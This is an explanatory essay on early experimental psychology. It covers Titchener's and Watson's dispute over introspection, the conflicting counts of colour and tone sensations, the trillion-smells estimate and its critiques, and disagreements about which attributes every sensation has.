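# Disagreement over the basic concepts of psychology (sensation, feeling, image) and what it means for measuring minds

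## What were the basic concepts of psychology, and what was the dispute about them?

In the decades around 1900, experimental psychologists tried to describe the mind by breaking conscious experience into its simplest components. Their main evidence came from introspection, in which trained people observed and reported their own experience under controlled conditions. Many of these psychologists worked with three kinds of component, sensations, mental images and feelings, but they never agreed on what these terms covered. They disagreed about which properties a sensation has, how many different sensations exist, and whether a feeling is a kind of sensation. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson used these disagreements to argue for abandoning introspection altogether. The dispute is an early example of people trying to measure something before agreeing on how to define it.

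Wilhelm Wundt had opened the first psychological laboratory, at Leipzig, only in 1879. Edward Bradford Titchener earned his doctorate under Wundt, built up a laboratory at Cornell University, and became the most determined advocate of introspection in the United States. His version of the method was one of several, and historians have since questioned whether introspection ever dominated psychology as completely as later textbooks claimed.

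### From stimulus to report

Titchener's laboratory manual of 1901–1905 contains an exercise in hearing "difference tones", and Schwitzgebel (2005) rebuilt it for the computer in *Difference Tone Training*. When two loud, pure tones sound together, listeners often hear a third, lower tone whose pitch corresponds to the difference between the two frequencies. For example, tones of 1000 and 800 hertz produce a third at about 200 hertz. There may be no sound wave of that frequency in the air; the usual explanation is that the ear distorts the sound that reaches it.

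The student first hears the two tones separately, several times, to get used to their pitch. Then both sound together, and the student listens for a lower tone. Titchener advised repeating this until the student felt entirely satisfied with the introspections. Next the student compares the low tone with reference tones (three in Schwitzgebel's version) and picks the one that matches. Later rounds use other musical intervals, then fainter and shorter tones. Titchener also collected written reports and expected them to include details such as whether the low tone came and went with attention or seemed to fuse with one of the others.

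An exercise like this looks much like ordinary physical observation, and Titchener (1910) insisted on the likeness in *A Text-Book of Psychology*. He defines observation as attending to something and recording it, and an experiment as an observation that one can repeat, isolate and vary. His first example uses two paper discs. One is a uniform violet, and the other is part red and part blue, colours that blend when the disc spins. The observer does not need to define "violet" to adjust the proportions of red and blue until the spinning disc matches the plain one. The observer does this twice, starting once from a mixture that is clearly too blue and once from one that is too red.

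Introspection is harder when the experimenter calls out a word and asks what it did in the observer's consciousness, or provokes annoyance and asks the observer to describe it. Putting an experience into words while it is happening changes it, and Titchener noted that anger disappears when one examines it. He suggested that the observer could wait until the experience was over and describe it from memory. Alternatively, the experimenter could repeat the trial many times, with the observer reporting only one stage each time, until the reports covered the whole experience. He thought a practised observer could even take notes during the experience without disturbing it. Observers needed a great deal of practice, and Wundt reputedly refused data from anyone who had completed fewer than 10,000 trials.

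### Elements, attributes and just noticeable differences

Titchener wanted psychology to establish what experience consists of, how its parts combine, and which processes in the nervous system accompany them. He defined an element as a part of experience that further analysis leaves unchanged, and he recognised three classes. Sensations, such as a patch of red, a tone or a touch of cold, are the elements of perception. Images are the elements of memory and imagination; they resemble sensations but occur without the matching stimulus, as when someone pictures an absent friend's face. Feelings, technically called "affections", are the elements of emotion, and Titchener allowed only two sorts, pleasantness and unpleasantness. He offered the list as a working hypothesis. Other psychologists wanted to add elements of relation, will or thought, and he remarked that every year a new candidate appeared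 and an older one was discarded.

Titchener used an analogy with chemistry to explain how mental elements could be sorted into classes even though they have no parts. Chemical elements are also simple substances, but they differ in properties such as opacity and the ability to conduct heat. Sensations likewise have properties, which psychologists called attributes, that let an observer describe them and tell them apart. For example, someone who strikes the same piano key softly and then hard hears a tone of the same quality (its pitch) at two intensities. Titchener held that every sensation has at least quality, intensity, duration and clearness (roughly, its prominence in attention).

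Psychologists studying intensity asked how small a difference a person can feel. Someone carrying a full shopping bag will not notice if a friend adds a grape, but will notice a melon. The just noticeable difference is the smallest addition that the carrier detects at a chosen rate, say three times out of four. It is calculated from many trials, because the same person will notice a given addition on one occasion and miss it on the next. Over a middle range, it grows in proportion to the starting amount. In Titchener's illustration, an observer who can just tell a stimulus of 10 units from one of 11 will need 22 to notice a change from 20, and 33 to notice a change from 30. Psychologists hoped to use the just noticeable difference as a unit for measuring sensation. It also suggested a way of counting sensations, one for every distinguishable step, which became one source of the dispute.

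### Watson's charge

Watson had spent nearly twelve years experimenting on animals, and he was tired of colleagues asking what his work had to do with consciousness. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) wrote that there was "no longer any guarantee that we all mean the same thing" by the terms then used in psychology.

Watson's first example was sensation. Psychologists defined a sensation by its attributes, so when they disagreed about the attributes, they disagreed about what the word meant. One psychologist would say that a visual sensation has quality, extension, duration and intensity. Another would add clearness, and a third, order. Watson doubted that any psychologist could define sensation in terms that three colleagues of different training would accept.

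The number of sensations was also unsettled. There might be only four colour sensations (red, green, yellow and blue) or an enormous number. Watson pointed out that yellow looks simple, yet shining red and green light on the same surface produces it. If instead every just noticeable step along the spectrum and every just noticeable increase in whiteness gives a new sensation, there are so many that the concept is useless for analysing experience or reconstructing it.

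Watson found three positions on feeling. Some psychologists held that feelings are attitudes, others that they are groups of sensations from inside the body, and a larger group that they are separate elements on a level with sensations. He did not think the disagreement was resolved by functional psychology, a newer school that asked what mental processes do for the organism. In his reading, its members kept the old terms and added the word "process" after each.

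Watson's sharpest complaint was about failed replications. When a chemist cannot reproduce a colleague's result, people suspect the apparatus or the purity of the chemicals. In psychology, Watson wrote, they blame the observer's training in introspection. An observer who cannot find several grades of clearness in attention is said to have introspected badly, and so is one who finds a feeling reasonably clear, because feelings are supposedly never clear. Watson pointed to real disputes, including one over whether thinking can occur without images and another over the "complication experiment", in which an observer judges where a moving pointer stood when a bell rang. In the dispute over that experiment, he wrote, each side had attacked the accuracy of the other's introspection. This is a serious worry, because observers cannot prove a laboratory wrong if it counts them as trained only when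 they find what it expects.

Watson gave no counts and mostly did not say who held which view. He also admitted to a deep bias and conceded that he might have been fighting a straw man. But the best support for his claim that psychologists disagreed comes from Titchener, who conceded in his textbook that the lists of attributes in different books "seldom correspond in all details" and that the psychology of feeling was still largely a matter of personal opinion. In *The Schema of Introspection*, published a year before Watson's article, Titchener (1912) argued that observers should describe experience in terms of elements and attributes, but admitted in the same passage that psychologists did not agree on the nature or number of either. He found the word "introspection" itself highly equivocal. In a footnote to the textbook, he advised students to finish the book before opening the further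 reading, because many of those works took an opposing view and might confuse them. This is sensible teaching advice, but it is also likely to produce observers who share one school's vocabulary.

Titchener and Watson differed more over whether psychologists would come to agree than over the facts. According to Watson, Titchener thought the differences natural in an undeveloped science. "Agreement will come with time," Titchener had written in his textbook, because observation grows finer the longer it goes on and the problem of the mental elements was no older than the middle of the previous century. Watson replied that only people who had fought and suffered for the system could believe this. He predicted that unless psychology discarded introspection, psychologists would still be divided two hundred years later on whether sounds have extension, whether intensity applies to colour, whether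 images differ from sensations in "texture", and hundreds of similar questions. He proposed making behaviour the subject matter of psychology instead, and Titchener replied to the proposal in 1914.

### Four things a dispute can be about

The disputes Watson gave as examples are not all alike, and what would settle each one depends on what it is about. Watson treated them all as signs of a single problem, and Titchener proposed the same remedy for all of them.

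Sometimes the dispute is only about how a word is used. Titchener complained that "feeling" is used for all sorts of things, as when we say that a surface feels rough, a person feels hungry, or a reader feels the truth of an argument. A psychologist who calls hunger a feeling and another who calls it a sensation may agree on everything that happens in a hungry person. If so, they disagree only about the word, and the disagreement ends once each explains what he means.

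The colours show a different problem, at least in part. Two observers can tell apart exactly the same steps in a spectrum and still count different numbers of elements. One counts only red, yellow, green and blue, because the others, such as orange, look like intermediates between these, while the other observer counts every step. They have different conventions for when two experiences count as two elements and when as one, so looking at the spectrum again will not settle which count is right.

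Other disputes concern the facts of experience. A deep tone sounds massive and a high one sounds small and sharp. According to Titchener, some psychologists took this volume to be an attribute of the tone itself, while others thought that it came from sight, because a deep tone reminds the listener of things that look large and soft. If both parties mean the same by "attribute", they are disagreeing about what goes on in a person who hears a tone. That is a substantive disagreement: it would remain if everyone used the words in the same way. (Both parties could also be right about themselves, if people differ.)

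Finally, a dispute can be about the reliability of the reports. At a meeting of experimental psychologists that Titchener described in 1912, critics cited experiments in which observers see something for a fraction of a second, then report things that were never shown and miss much of what was. The critics argued that introspection is therefore wholly unreliable. Titchener answered that the observer's job is to describe the experience that the flash produced. A report might be wildly wrong about the letters on the card and still describe the experience accurately. He called judging the report by the card the stimulus error, which means confusing a sensation with its cause. His logic is sound, but it rules out checking reports against the card, the one standard that other people could inspect.

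Titchener's patience suits only some of these cases. Longer and finer observation may well settle a question of fact and may expose careless reporting, but it cannot fix the meaning of a word or choose a counting rule, because people have to decide those. Watson's forecast is too strong for the same reason. Psychologists could soon have agreed on a rule for counting colours and gone on introspecting.

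In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of dispute one has. Suppose two students do the exercise with the 1000 and 800 hertz tones, and one reports three tones while the other reports two. Schwitzgebel gives three possible explanations for a failure like the second student's. The low tone may be a distinct part of her experience that she has not yet picked out. It may contribute to the overall sound without being separable from it, even in principle. Or it may not be part of her experience at all. He sees no straightforward way to choose between these explanations. If she has overlooked the tone, her report is wrong. If the tone is absent, the two students' experiences differ. If it is an inseparable part of the overall sound, whether it counts as a third tone depends on the counting rule. She may also be using the word "tone" only for the notes the experimenter played. She would report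 two tones in all of these cases.

Further questions help up to a point. Asking her what she means by a tone can help show whether the disagreement is only about words. She can also be asked to pick the matching pitch from several, but a correct choice is weaker evidence than it looks. *Difference Tone Training* points out that a listener may choose the right tone because it seems to fit the chord better than the others, or because she has noticed how the answers rise from one trial to the next. If she practises for a week and then reports three tones, the training may have improved her report or changed what she hears. In *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, Schwitzgebel accepts that any study of conscious experience has to trust introspective reports to some extent, but holds that they often don't deserve that trust.

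Comparing reports from different laboratories was harder still, because laboratories collected them differently. In a 1912 article, Titchener reviewed how several German psychologists had studied thinking. Karl Marbe's observers seem to have described their experiences in the standard psychological terms. Karl Bühler let his observers choose their own words and sometimes warned them against technical ones. Narziss Ach questioned his observers closely after each trial. Through this questioning he arrived at a new kind of experience, an "awareness" of knowing something without any picture or word for it, which he then found in all his observers. Psychologists at Cornell came to regard such questioning as dangerous. Ach's questions may have drawn out something his observers had overlooked, or taught them a new way to describe what they had been reporting all along, and their reports would read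 much the same either way.

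## How many different sensations are there?

Watson wrote that there might be four colour sensations or an enormous number, and Titchener had already published an enormous number. In *An Outline of Psychology* (1897), Titchener went through the senses one by one, gave the number of sensations each supplies, and arrived at a total of "more than 42,415", of which 30,850 came from the eye. Oswald Külpe, another of Wundt's students, had started from almost the same measurements in *Outlines of Psychology* (1895), but his figures for the eye add up to only about 950. Titchener knew those figures well because he had translated the book into English.

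### Counting by just noticeable steps

Both men counted a new sensation wherever an observer could just notice a change. Titchener explained how to do this for greys with two cardboard discs, one black and one white. The experimenter slits each disc from the edge to the centre, slots them together so that the white can cover any proportion of the black, and spins them until they blur into an even grey. The experimenter then widens the white sector from trial to trial until the observer can just tell the grey from a plain black disc. That grey becomes the standard for finding the next one. Repeating this from the deepest black to the brightest white gives 700 greys, though ordinary English has only about five names for them.

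To count hues, the experimenter projects two identical spectra on a wall, one above the other, and covers each with a screen that has a narrow slit in it. Both slits first show the same red. The observer moves the lower screen until its colour looks just noticeably different from the upper one, then moves the upper screen until its colour looks just noticeably different from the lower one. The observer keeps alternating between the screens until reaching the violet end. Together with the purples, which the spectrum lacks, this gives about 150 hues. A similar procedure with pairs of tuning forks, in which small weights lower the pitch of one fork, gives about 11,000 tones.

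Külpe calculated his greys. If the just noticeable difference is always the same fraction of the light already there, nobody has to go through every step. Each light in the series is then a fixed multiple of the one before, and the number of lights is

n = log(l / a) / log(e) + 1

where a is the darkest light, l is the brightest, and e is the ratio between neighbours. He set a at 1, l at 1000 and the just noticeable difference at one part in a hundred, which makes e equal to 1.01. The formula gives about 695, and he printed 696. He then added 104 for lights outside this range, a figure he seems to have picked in order to reach a round 800.

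He admitted that the result was little more than a guess. Laboratories disagreed about the size of the just noticeable difference for brightness, partly because they had used different light sources (daylight or lamps) and compared different things (shadows or grey papers). Some had also taken more care than others to let the observer's eyes adapt to the light. The count depends heavily on the size of this difference, since the same formula gives about 350 greys if it is one part in fifty and nearly 1,400 if it is one part in two hundred.

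The arithmetic for tones is simpler, because over much of the musical range the just noticeable difference is a fixed number of vibrations per second. Külpe took it to be half a vibration for tones between 16 and 64 vibrations per second, a fifth of a vibration from there to 1,024, and half a vibration again up to 4,096. Dividing each range by its step gives 97, 4,800 and 6,144 tones. He allowed only 23 more for everything higher, since even practised listeners could not tell 12,288 vibrations from 16,384. The total is 11,064 tones, while music uses about 85 notes. More than half of these tones lie above 1,024 vibrations, where he assumed an average step of half a vibration. If the true average were one vibration, the total would fall by about 3,000. He estimated that the ear discriminates simple noises, meaning sounds too short to have a clear pitch, twenty times less finely than tones,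 which gives 553 noises.

The remaining senses hardly affect the total, adding only fifteen sensations in Titchener's table. These are four tastes, four skin sensations (pressure, pain, heat and cold), and seven sensations, some of them doubtful, from the tendons, the digestive tract, the lungs, the sex organs and the organ of balance. He put a question mark beside the nose.

Even with perfect measurements, a count of steps would not quite be a count of sensations. An observer who needs a brightness difference of one part in a hundred to tell two greys apart could not distinguish a grey of brightness 100.6 from one of 100 or one of 101.2, but could distinguish those two from each other. If greys that look alike always produced the same sensation, all three would produce the same sensation, and the observer could not tell any of them apart. So the figure of 700 is better read as the number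 of just noticeable steps that fit between black and white. Someone who started from a slightly different grey would divide the series at different places.

### Adding the steps or multiplying them

The gap between 950 and 30,850 comes from colours such as pink and brown. The two textbooks both give 150 hues and similar figures for hearing, and their counts of greys differ by only 100.

Mixing white light with red light produces pink, but Titchener counted pink, brown and mauve as simple sensations, as elementary as red. In principle, any of the 150 hues could combine with any of the 700 greys, making 105,000 colours. But the more white or black a colour contains, the harder it is to tell from other colours, so he allowed about 200 distinguishable tints and shades for each hue, or 30,000 in all. Adding the 700 greys and the 150 pure hues gives 30,850. The 30,000 tints and shades, a figure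 he reached by multiplication, make up seven-tenths of the elements in his catalogue.

Külpe had considered whether paler and darker versions of a hue were new simple qualities, and decided that they were not. He wrote that rose is a purple with less saturation (purity of colour) and more brightness, and that brown belongs in the series that runs from red, orange and yellow to a darkish grey. He thought every colour we see combines two simple qualities, a hue and a brightness, which is probably why he never multiplied the number of hues by the number of brightnesses.

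Suppose an observer can tell apart five greys, four hues (red, orange, yellow and green), and three tints of each hue. If we count only the greys and hues, the observer has 5 + 4 = 9 visual sensations. If we also count each tint, the same discriminations give 5 + 4 + (4 × 3) = 21. Now suppose that practice doubles the number of greys, of hues and of tints for each hue. The first count doubles to 18, while the second more than triples, to 10 + 8 + (8 × 6) = 66. The total is much more sensitive to how finely people discriminate when the rule multiplies hues by tints.

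The same is true of the real figures. Titchener's steps would have given 850 visual sensations if he had added them, and Külpe's would have given 30,950 if he had multiplied them as Titchener did. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the counting rule, and further experiments with discs and spectra could not have closed it.

The choice still matters, because it can reverse a comparison. The ear has about twelve times as many sensations as the eye by the adding rule, but the eye has nearly three times as many as the ear when one counts the tints. Külpe called hearing the richest sense after vision, although his figures suggest the opposite, so he evidently did not measure richness by the count. Both men also treated the two senses unequally, because they counted each step of brightness as a new quality but a louder tone as the same quality at a greater strength. If every distinguishable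 loudness of every tone were a new element, the ear would easily have more sensations than the eye, even with the tints counted.

Which rule is better depends on what the list is for. A count of the colours a painter could usefully distinguish should include the pinks and browns. The shorter list is better as a set of ingredients for describing all the other colours, because "purple, pale and bright" already describes rose. Titchener wanted elements of this second kind, as the units that combine into perceptions and ideas, so his long list is the odder choice. He could reply that he saw pink as one colour and could not divide it into a red and a white, which is true to how pink looks. But one can also attend to the hue of a pink and ignore how light it is, which favours the shorter list.

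### Simple and mixed colours

The German physiologist Ewald Hering counted far fewer sensations than either textbook. As Külpe reports the theory, there are only six simple visual qualities: red, yellow, green, blue, black and white. The rest look mixed, and according to Hering anyone can see red and yellow in orange, and black and white in grey. He connected the six qualities with three substances in the visual system, each of which can break down or rebuild. One substance provides red and green, another yellow and blue, and the third white and black.

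Külpe answered that language had misled people about colour. We say "yellowish green" because we have no separate word for that colour, and the compound word makes the colour seem compound. Red, yellow, green and blue have short names because they are the colours of familiar and interesting things. Titchener took the same view and supported it with etymology. "Red" is related to old words for blood, and the Greek words for yellow and green come from words for young vegetation.

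This argument about names is weaker than it seems. Külpe pointed out that the names "purple", "violet" and "orange" contain no hint of any other colour, yet people took these colours for mixtures too, so the names cannot have caused the judgment in those cases. His better argument was that a sensation may resemble two others without being a mixture of them. A town halfway between two cities is not made of those cities. Hering could still insist that he saw the red in the orange and not just a likeness to red. The disagreement then becomes hard to state, let alone settle, because both men would put orange in the same place between red and yellow.

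Hering's theory also had testable consequences. If red and green depend on one substance, and yellow and blue on another, partial colour blindness should remove colours in those pairs. Külpe objected that the known cases were more varied. He mentioned one person who could not see violet, green or yellow, and for whom mixtures of red and blue produced every remaining colour. One case is weak evidence against a theory, but introspection into how orange looks could never provide evidence of this kind. There can therefore be an answer to how the eye works even if there is none to how many colours are simple.

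An older theory, which Thomas Young proposed and Hermann von Helmholtz developed, recognised just three primary colour sensations, red, green and violet, because mixtures of those three lights can produce all the hues. Külpe's reply, that sensations need not mix just because lights do, seems decisive against this theory. White light contains every visible wavelength and is physically about as complicated as light can be, yet white looks perfectly simple. The same reply answers Watson's example of yellow. Red and green light together produce yellow, but this is a fact about light and the eye and does not show that the experience of yellow has parts.

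### Whether adults have pure sensations

All these counts assume that an adult's experience contains sensations that can be listed. William James had already rejected that assumption in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He called a pure sensation "an abstraction" and thought that only a newborn baby could have one. He argued that every impression leaves a trace in the brain, so the next impression acts on a slightly different brain and revives some of what came before. An adult who feels heat or sees red also recognises it and relates it to other things.

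James saw no reason to believe that the mind has a separate pocket for toothache, which is full when the tooth hurts and half full when we merely think about it. The idea is tempting because we feel the same pain again and again. But the thought that a painful attack of gout is over is pleasant, and it need not contain a faint copy of the pain. More generally, James denied that clusters of sensations could build up our more intellectual states of mind.

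James accepted that people know simple qualities at first hand. A pupil born blind can learn everything in a school optics course and still lack something any sighted baby has. But he objected to the idea that such qualities are recurring parts from which the mind assembles everything else. Taken strictly, his view leaves nothing to count, since he held that no two successive thoughts are ever exactly the same.

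His objection counts against Titchener's interpretation of the experiments, not the results themselves. An observer can tell 700 greys apart whether or not the mind has parts. But Titchener described each of more than forty thousand qualities as a distinct element that can blend with others to form perceptions and ideas. The experiments show which differences people notice, but not that perceptions are made of the things they tell apart. On a separate point, Titchener conceded that the list summarized work by many observers and that no single person had ever experienced all of it.

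Külpe was closer to James than his tables suggest. He accepted that hue never appears without some brightness, so an observer can study hue only by disregarding brightness as far as possible. His count therefore includes 150 hues that nobody has ever experienced on their own, and leaves out the pinks and browns that people actually see.

### A trillion smells

Neither textbook could give the number of different smells. With light and sound, an experimenter can gradually vary one physical quantity and ask when the observer notices a change, but nobody had such a scale for smells. Titchener suggested tiring the nose instead. A person who sniffs tincture of iodine until the smell disappears can still smell oil of lavender but not alcohol. This method helps to sort smells into groups, but it does not give a total.

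In 2014 Bushdid and colleagues proposed a method for getting around the problem and concluded that people can discriminate at least a trillion smells. Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, reran the analysis on the original data and found that the method could produce almost any answer.

Bushdid and colleagues made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 kinds of molecule, chosen from a set of 128. They asked 26 people to tell pairs of mixtures apart, in a test where guessing had a one-in-three chance of being right. Some pairs had most of their molecules in common and others had few or none, and the team tested 20 pairs at each degree of overlap. People did better when the mixtures had less in common. The team counted a pair as distinguishable if people did significantly better on it than guessing would allow, and found that half of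 the pairs passed this test when the overlap was about 51 per cent. For mixtures of 30, this means two mixtures typically became distinguishable once they differed in about 15 molecules.

The remaining step was to calculate how many mixtures could all be that different from one another. Six molecules, A to F, for example, can make 20 different mixtures of three. If people could tell any two of these apart, there would be 20 smells. If they could tell two mixtures apart only when they had no molecule in common, the largest set of mixtures that all smelled different would have two members, such as ABC and DEF. With 128 molecules and mixtures of 30, there are more than 10²⁹ possible mixtures. The distance between two mixtures is the number of molecules by which they differ. The formula divides the number of possible mixtures by the number that lie within half the critical distance of any given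 mixture.

Gerkin and Castro kept the data and the formula for the 30-molecule mixtures and changed only the amount of testing and the threshold for statistical significance. When they imagined a larger study, they assumed the additional results would resemble the real ones.

| Pairs tested at each degree of overlap | Significance threshold | Estimated number of smells |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in the original study) | 0.05 | about 2 trillion |
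| 5 | 0.05 | about 4,560 |
| 185 | 0.05 | about 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 20 | 0.001 | about 8,940 |

The lowest and highest estimates the formula can produce for these mixtures are 4,560 and 1.5 × 10²⁹. The estimate also falls to the minimum with 7 participants and reaches the maximum with 135, which would mean that every possible mixture smells different from every other.

A larger study should make an estimate more precise without pushing it steadily in one direction. This one rises because the analysis assumes that people can tell two smells apart if they do significantly better than guessing. Suppose that people pick correctly 40 per cent of the time when guessing would give 33. That result is not significantly better than guessing after 20 trials, but it is after 2,000, even though their ability to tell the smells apart has not changed. As the study grows, more pairs pass the test, the critical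 distance shrinks, and the estimated number of smells rises sharply.

Gerkin and Castro also tried to avoid this by replacing the significance test with a chosen success rate, as in the older work on just noticeable differences. But performance improved so gradually as the overlap fell that no rate stood out as the natural one to use. The estimated number of smells is far higher for the worst participant at a 40 per cent success rate than for the best participant at 60 per cent.

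Gerkin and Castro also found that the claim treats an upper limit as a lower one. The formula gives the largest number of mixtures that could fit, so it could only support the claim that people can discriminate at most a trillion smells. They say the true number may be in the trillions, or higher, or lower, and that the method cannot be used to determine which.

The smell researchers agreed to count whatever people can tell apart, and were not arguing about what a sensation is. Their total still depended on what "can tell apart" means, far more than in the older work. Greys form a single line from black to white, so halving the just noticeable difference roughly doubles Külpe's count. Mixtures of 30 molecules can differ in a great many ways at once, so a modest change in the critical distance changes the total by a factor of millions or more.

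Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, also rejected the trillion-smell claim and blamed the mathematics used to extrapolate from a small sample. He asked instead how many dimensions smell has, meaning how many independent ways smells can vary. Colour has three, which is why three suitable lights can reproduce so many colours and why lights made of quite different wavelengths can look the same. The number of possible mixtures of wavelengths is therefore a poor guide to the number of colours people see, and the number of possible mixtures of molecules may be just as poor a guide to the number of smells. Counting dimensions also has an advantage over the older totals, since colour varies in hue, saturation and brightness whether one counts 950 visual sensations or 30,850.

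## Which properties does every sensation have?

Counting the dimensions of a sense, as Meister proposed for smell, first requires a list of the ways in which its sensations can vary. The lists of attributes were supposed to provide this, but they differed from one another, as Watson complained. Külpe thought that a sensation consists entirely of its attributes, so that describing them all describes the sensation completely.

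### The lists

In *Outlines of Psychology*, Wundt (1897) gave sensations only two attributes, quality and intensity. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist best known for his experiments on memory, gave them many more. In *Lectures on the Elementary Psychology of Feeling and Attention*, Titchener (1908) compared the two lists to show how far psychologists were from agreement. He then offered his own list, which was longer than the one he had given eleven years earlier.

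| Psychologist | Date | Attributes of all sensations | Attributes of some sensations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Külpe | 1893 | quality, duration | intensity (not in sight); extent (sight and skin) |
| Wundt | 1897 | quality, intensity | none |
| Titchener | 1897 | quality, intensity, duration | extent (sight and pressure on the skin) |
| Ebbinghaus | 1905 | extent, duration, movement and change, likeness and difference, unity and multiplicity | special attributes for particular senses |
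| Titchener | 1908 | quality, intensity, duration, clearness | extent (sight, the skin senses and some internal sensations) |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Wundt's list omits duration, yet he wrote in the same book that simple noises vary in intensity and duration. He did not count duration or extent as properties of a single sensation because he explained our experience of time and space by the way sensations combine.

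Titchener's list grew partly because he divided old attributes. In 1897 he gave a patch of colour four attributes: quality, intensity, extent and duration. By 1908 he gave it seven, because he had added clearness and split quality into hue, tint (lightness) and chroma (saturation). In his 1910 textbook, he remarked that specialists tend to find more attributes than general psychologists do, because any kind of sensation looks more complicated when studied more closely. Specialists in hearing, for example, claimed to find three attributes in a tone's quality, which most people would describe simply as its pitch.

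### Two tests for an attribute

Psychologists had two tests for deciding which properties belonged on the list. Under the usual definition, which Titchener examined in his 1908 lectures, an attribute must be inseparable from the sensation and able to vary independently. An attribute is inseparable if it is present whenever the sensation is, and if the sensation vanishes when the attribute falls to zero. It varies independently if it can change while the other attributes stay the same.

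Striking a tuning fork harder changes only the loudness of its tone, and laying a finger on the prongs changes only the duration. A tone cannot exist without loudness or duration, so both properties pass both tests. Pitch does too, since a second fork can sound a different note just as loudly and for just as long. Titchener thought in 1897 that size did not belong on the list for tones. He did not think a bass note was larger than a treble note in the way that the red of a peony is larger than the red of a rose, even though people say the bass note has more "volume".

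A patch of grey paper is a harder case, because the observer cannot make the sensation stronger without also changing its quality. If more light makes the patch look brighter, it also looks like a different grey. Its size and duration still behave as they should. One can cut the paper smaller or cover it sooner without changing the grey, and a patch with no size cannot be seen.

Turning the brightness down does not give a clear result either. A tone can fade to silence, but a grey that grows steadily darker ends in black, which these psychologists counted as a sensation. Külpe pointed out that even an eye at complete rest sees a "subjective black", so the sensation of brightness has no zero point.

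Saturation raises a similar difficulty. If a red patch loses all its saturation, the red disappears but a grey patch remains. Whether the sensation has vanished or only changed depends on when two experiences count as the same sensation, and psychologists needed the list of attributes to help decide that.

The test of independent variation also fails at the extremes. Titchener arranged the colours in a double pyramid, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the greys on a line between them. The hues run around the middle, and colours become more saturated further from the central line. The pyramid narrows towards its tips, so a blue that is almost black can vary in saturation much less than a medium blue can. Titchener concluded that some attributes are "bound" to others and that the test is useful only for a preliminary survey.

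Titchener found more examples on the skin. A spot sensitive to pressure gives a tickle when touched very lightly, then a quivering or hard pressure, and finally a grainy one. A spot sensitive to pain gives an itch, then a prick or sting, and then pain. Only the strength of the stimulus has increased, but the quality of the sensation has changed. The qualities can also overlap, as when a sting is itchy. Titchener took this overlap as a sign that one sensation can have several qualities at once, though he acknowledged the objection that an itchy sting may be two sensations blended together. The objection looks right by his own test of inseparability, since a sting can occur without an itch.

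For extent and duration he used a simpler method. He said extent is what we attend to when asked how large a sensation is or what shape it has, and duration is what we attend to when asked how long it lasts. When asked for more, he replied that "you cannot define the indefinable". That is reasonable, because no definition of "red" would help someone who had never seen it either. But the method works only if everyone who hears the question attends to the same thing. People can check their judgments of size against one another fairly easily, but it is much less clear what two people attend to when asked how intense a grey is.

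### Does a brighter grey have more intensity?

Ewald Hering, who recognised only six simple visual qualities, denied that the series from black to white has intensity in the usual sense, and he still held this view in 1907. Külpe agreed with him in 1893, arguing that a change in brightness replaces one grey with another rather than making the same grey stronger or weaker.

Külpe argued that our words for quality ("white", "grey", "black") and the words that seem to describe strength ("bright", "dark") describe the same sensations, but compare them with different things. "Dark" and "bright" compare a sensation with other brightnesses, while "white" mainly means that it is free of colour. So snow can be whiter than a grey sky and yet darker. This explains why we need both sets of words without treating quality and strength as two separate properties of the sensation.

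Others described the same greys differently. Franz Hillebrand suggested in 1889 that visual sensations might have an intensity that never varies and that no observation could reveal. Titchener thought visual sensations do have degrees of intensity. He accepted that their quality changes at the same time, but believed an observer can partly ignore this change and attend to the intensity alone. He called this "analogical abstraction" because the observer has to rely on what intensity is like in other cases, such as a tone that grows louder.

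The psychologist Georg Elias Müller proposed a physiological explanation for why the quality and intensity of a grey should always change together. In his theory, the retinal processes that lead to white and to black work against each other, so when both are stimulated at once, only the difference between them has an effect. The brain adds a constant grey. Light can push this grey towards white or black, but it cannot strengthen the white and black components together, as a more intense version of the same grey would require.

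Titchener reported that Külpe had since accepted that visual sensations have intensity, though perhaps not Müller's explanation. Titchener considered the episode a success for psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on stimuli and on processes in the nervous system. Müller's theory explained why introspection had left psychologists divided over whether the greys form a scale of intensities, qualities or both.

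Both sides already agreed that nobody can make a grey more intense without changing its shade, and the theory explains why. Müller himself stated that the same shade of grey never occurs at noticeably different intensities, and Külpe had based his denial on the same observation. If the theory is true, it explains what happens in the eye and brain when a grey becomes lighter, but it doesn't settle whether to describe the result as a change of quality, of intensity or of both. Most of this dispute is therefore about definitions. The exception is Titchener's claim that he could pick out the intensity by ignoring the quality, but he gave no way of telling whether an observer who tried this had succeeded.

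Titchener came close to saying the same about whether a difference in strength can itself make a different sensation. The philosopher Hermann Lotze had observed that a strong sour does not taste like a weak one, which suggests that it can. Titchener conceded that, in strict logic, any noticeable change in an attribute gives a new sensation. But he kept the custom of calling sensations different only when their qualities differ, because he saw nothing to gain from changing it. He called the classification of sensations a matter of "utility, of expediency" and said that the question was not scientifically important.

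### Do tones have volume?

Psychologists also disagreed about why deep tones seem big and high ones small. James had treated this as a sign that all sensations are spatial to some degree, and argued that nobody could conceive of a cannon's explosion as filling a small space. Külpe thought that people who spoke of the extent of a tone were using a metaphor, or thinking of the space around them or of something they associated with the sound.

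Titchener objected to James's example because the listener knows the noise comes from a cannon, which is large. The noise is also loud, and a loud sound may seem enormous in a different way from a deep one. He suggested listening instead to a row of tuning forks from bass to treble. The deep tones sound bigger and more diffuse, he wrote, and the high ones smaller, thinner and sharper. But "milder" and "softer" also suit the deep tones, just as "shriller" and "harder" suit the high ones. He concluded that volume is certainly an attribute of tones but probably not a kind of size. He described it as a second quality alongside pitch, much as tint is alongside hue.

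He also warned against taking the word "volume" too seriously, since "high" and "low" are spatial words too, and nobody concludes that a high note is further from the ground. This is a fair point, but it also counts against his own demonstration, in which he asked listeners whether a set of adjectives fitted the facts. People can agree that a bass note is "soft" and a treble note "hard" because those words suit other things that go with low and high sounds. A mouse squeaks and a bull bellows, so a lifetime of hearing animals might be enough to make low notes seem large.

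In 1910 Titchener gave a general reason why such cases are hard to decide. The nervous system has a long history and is full of direct connections, so a separate experience that has always accompanied a sensation may come to look like part of it. If so, practice at listening to tones may not help, because the observer may be unable to hear the tone without the accompanying experience.

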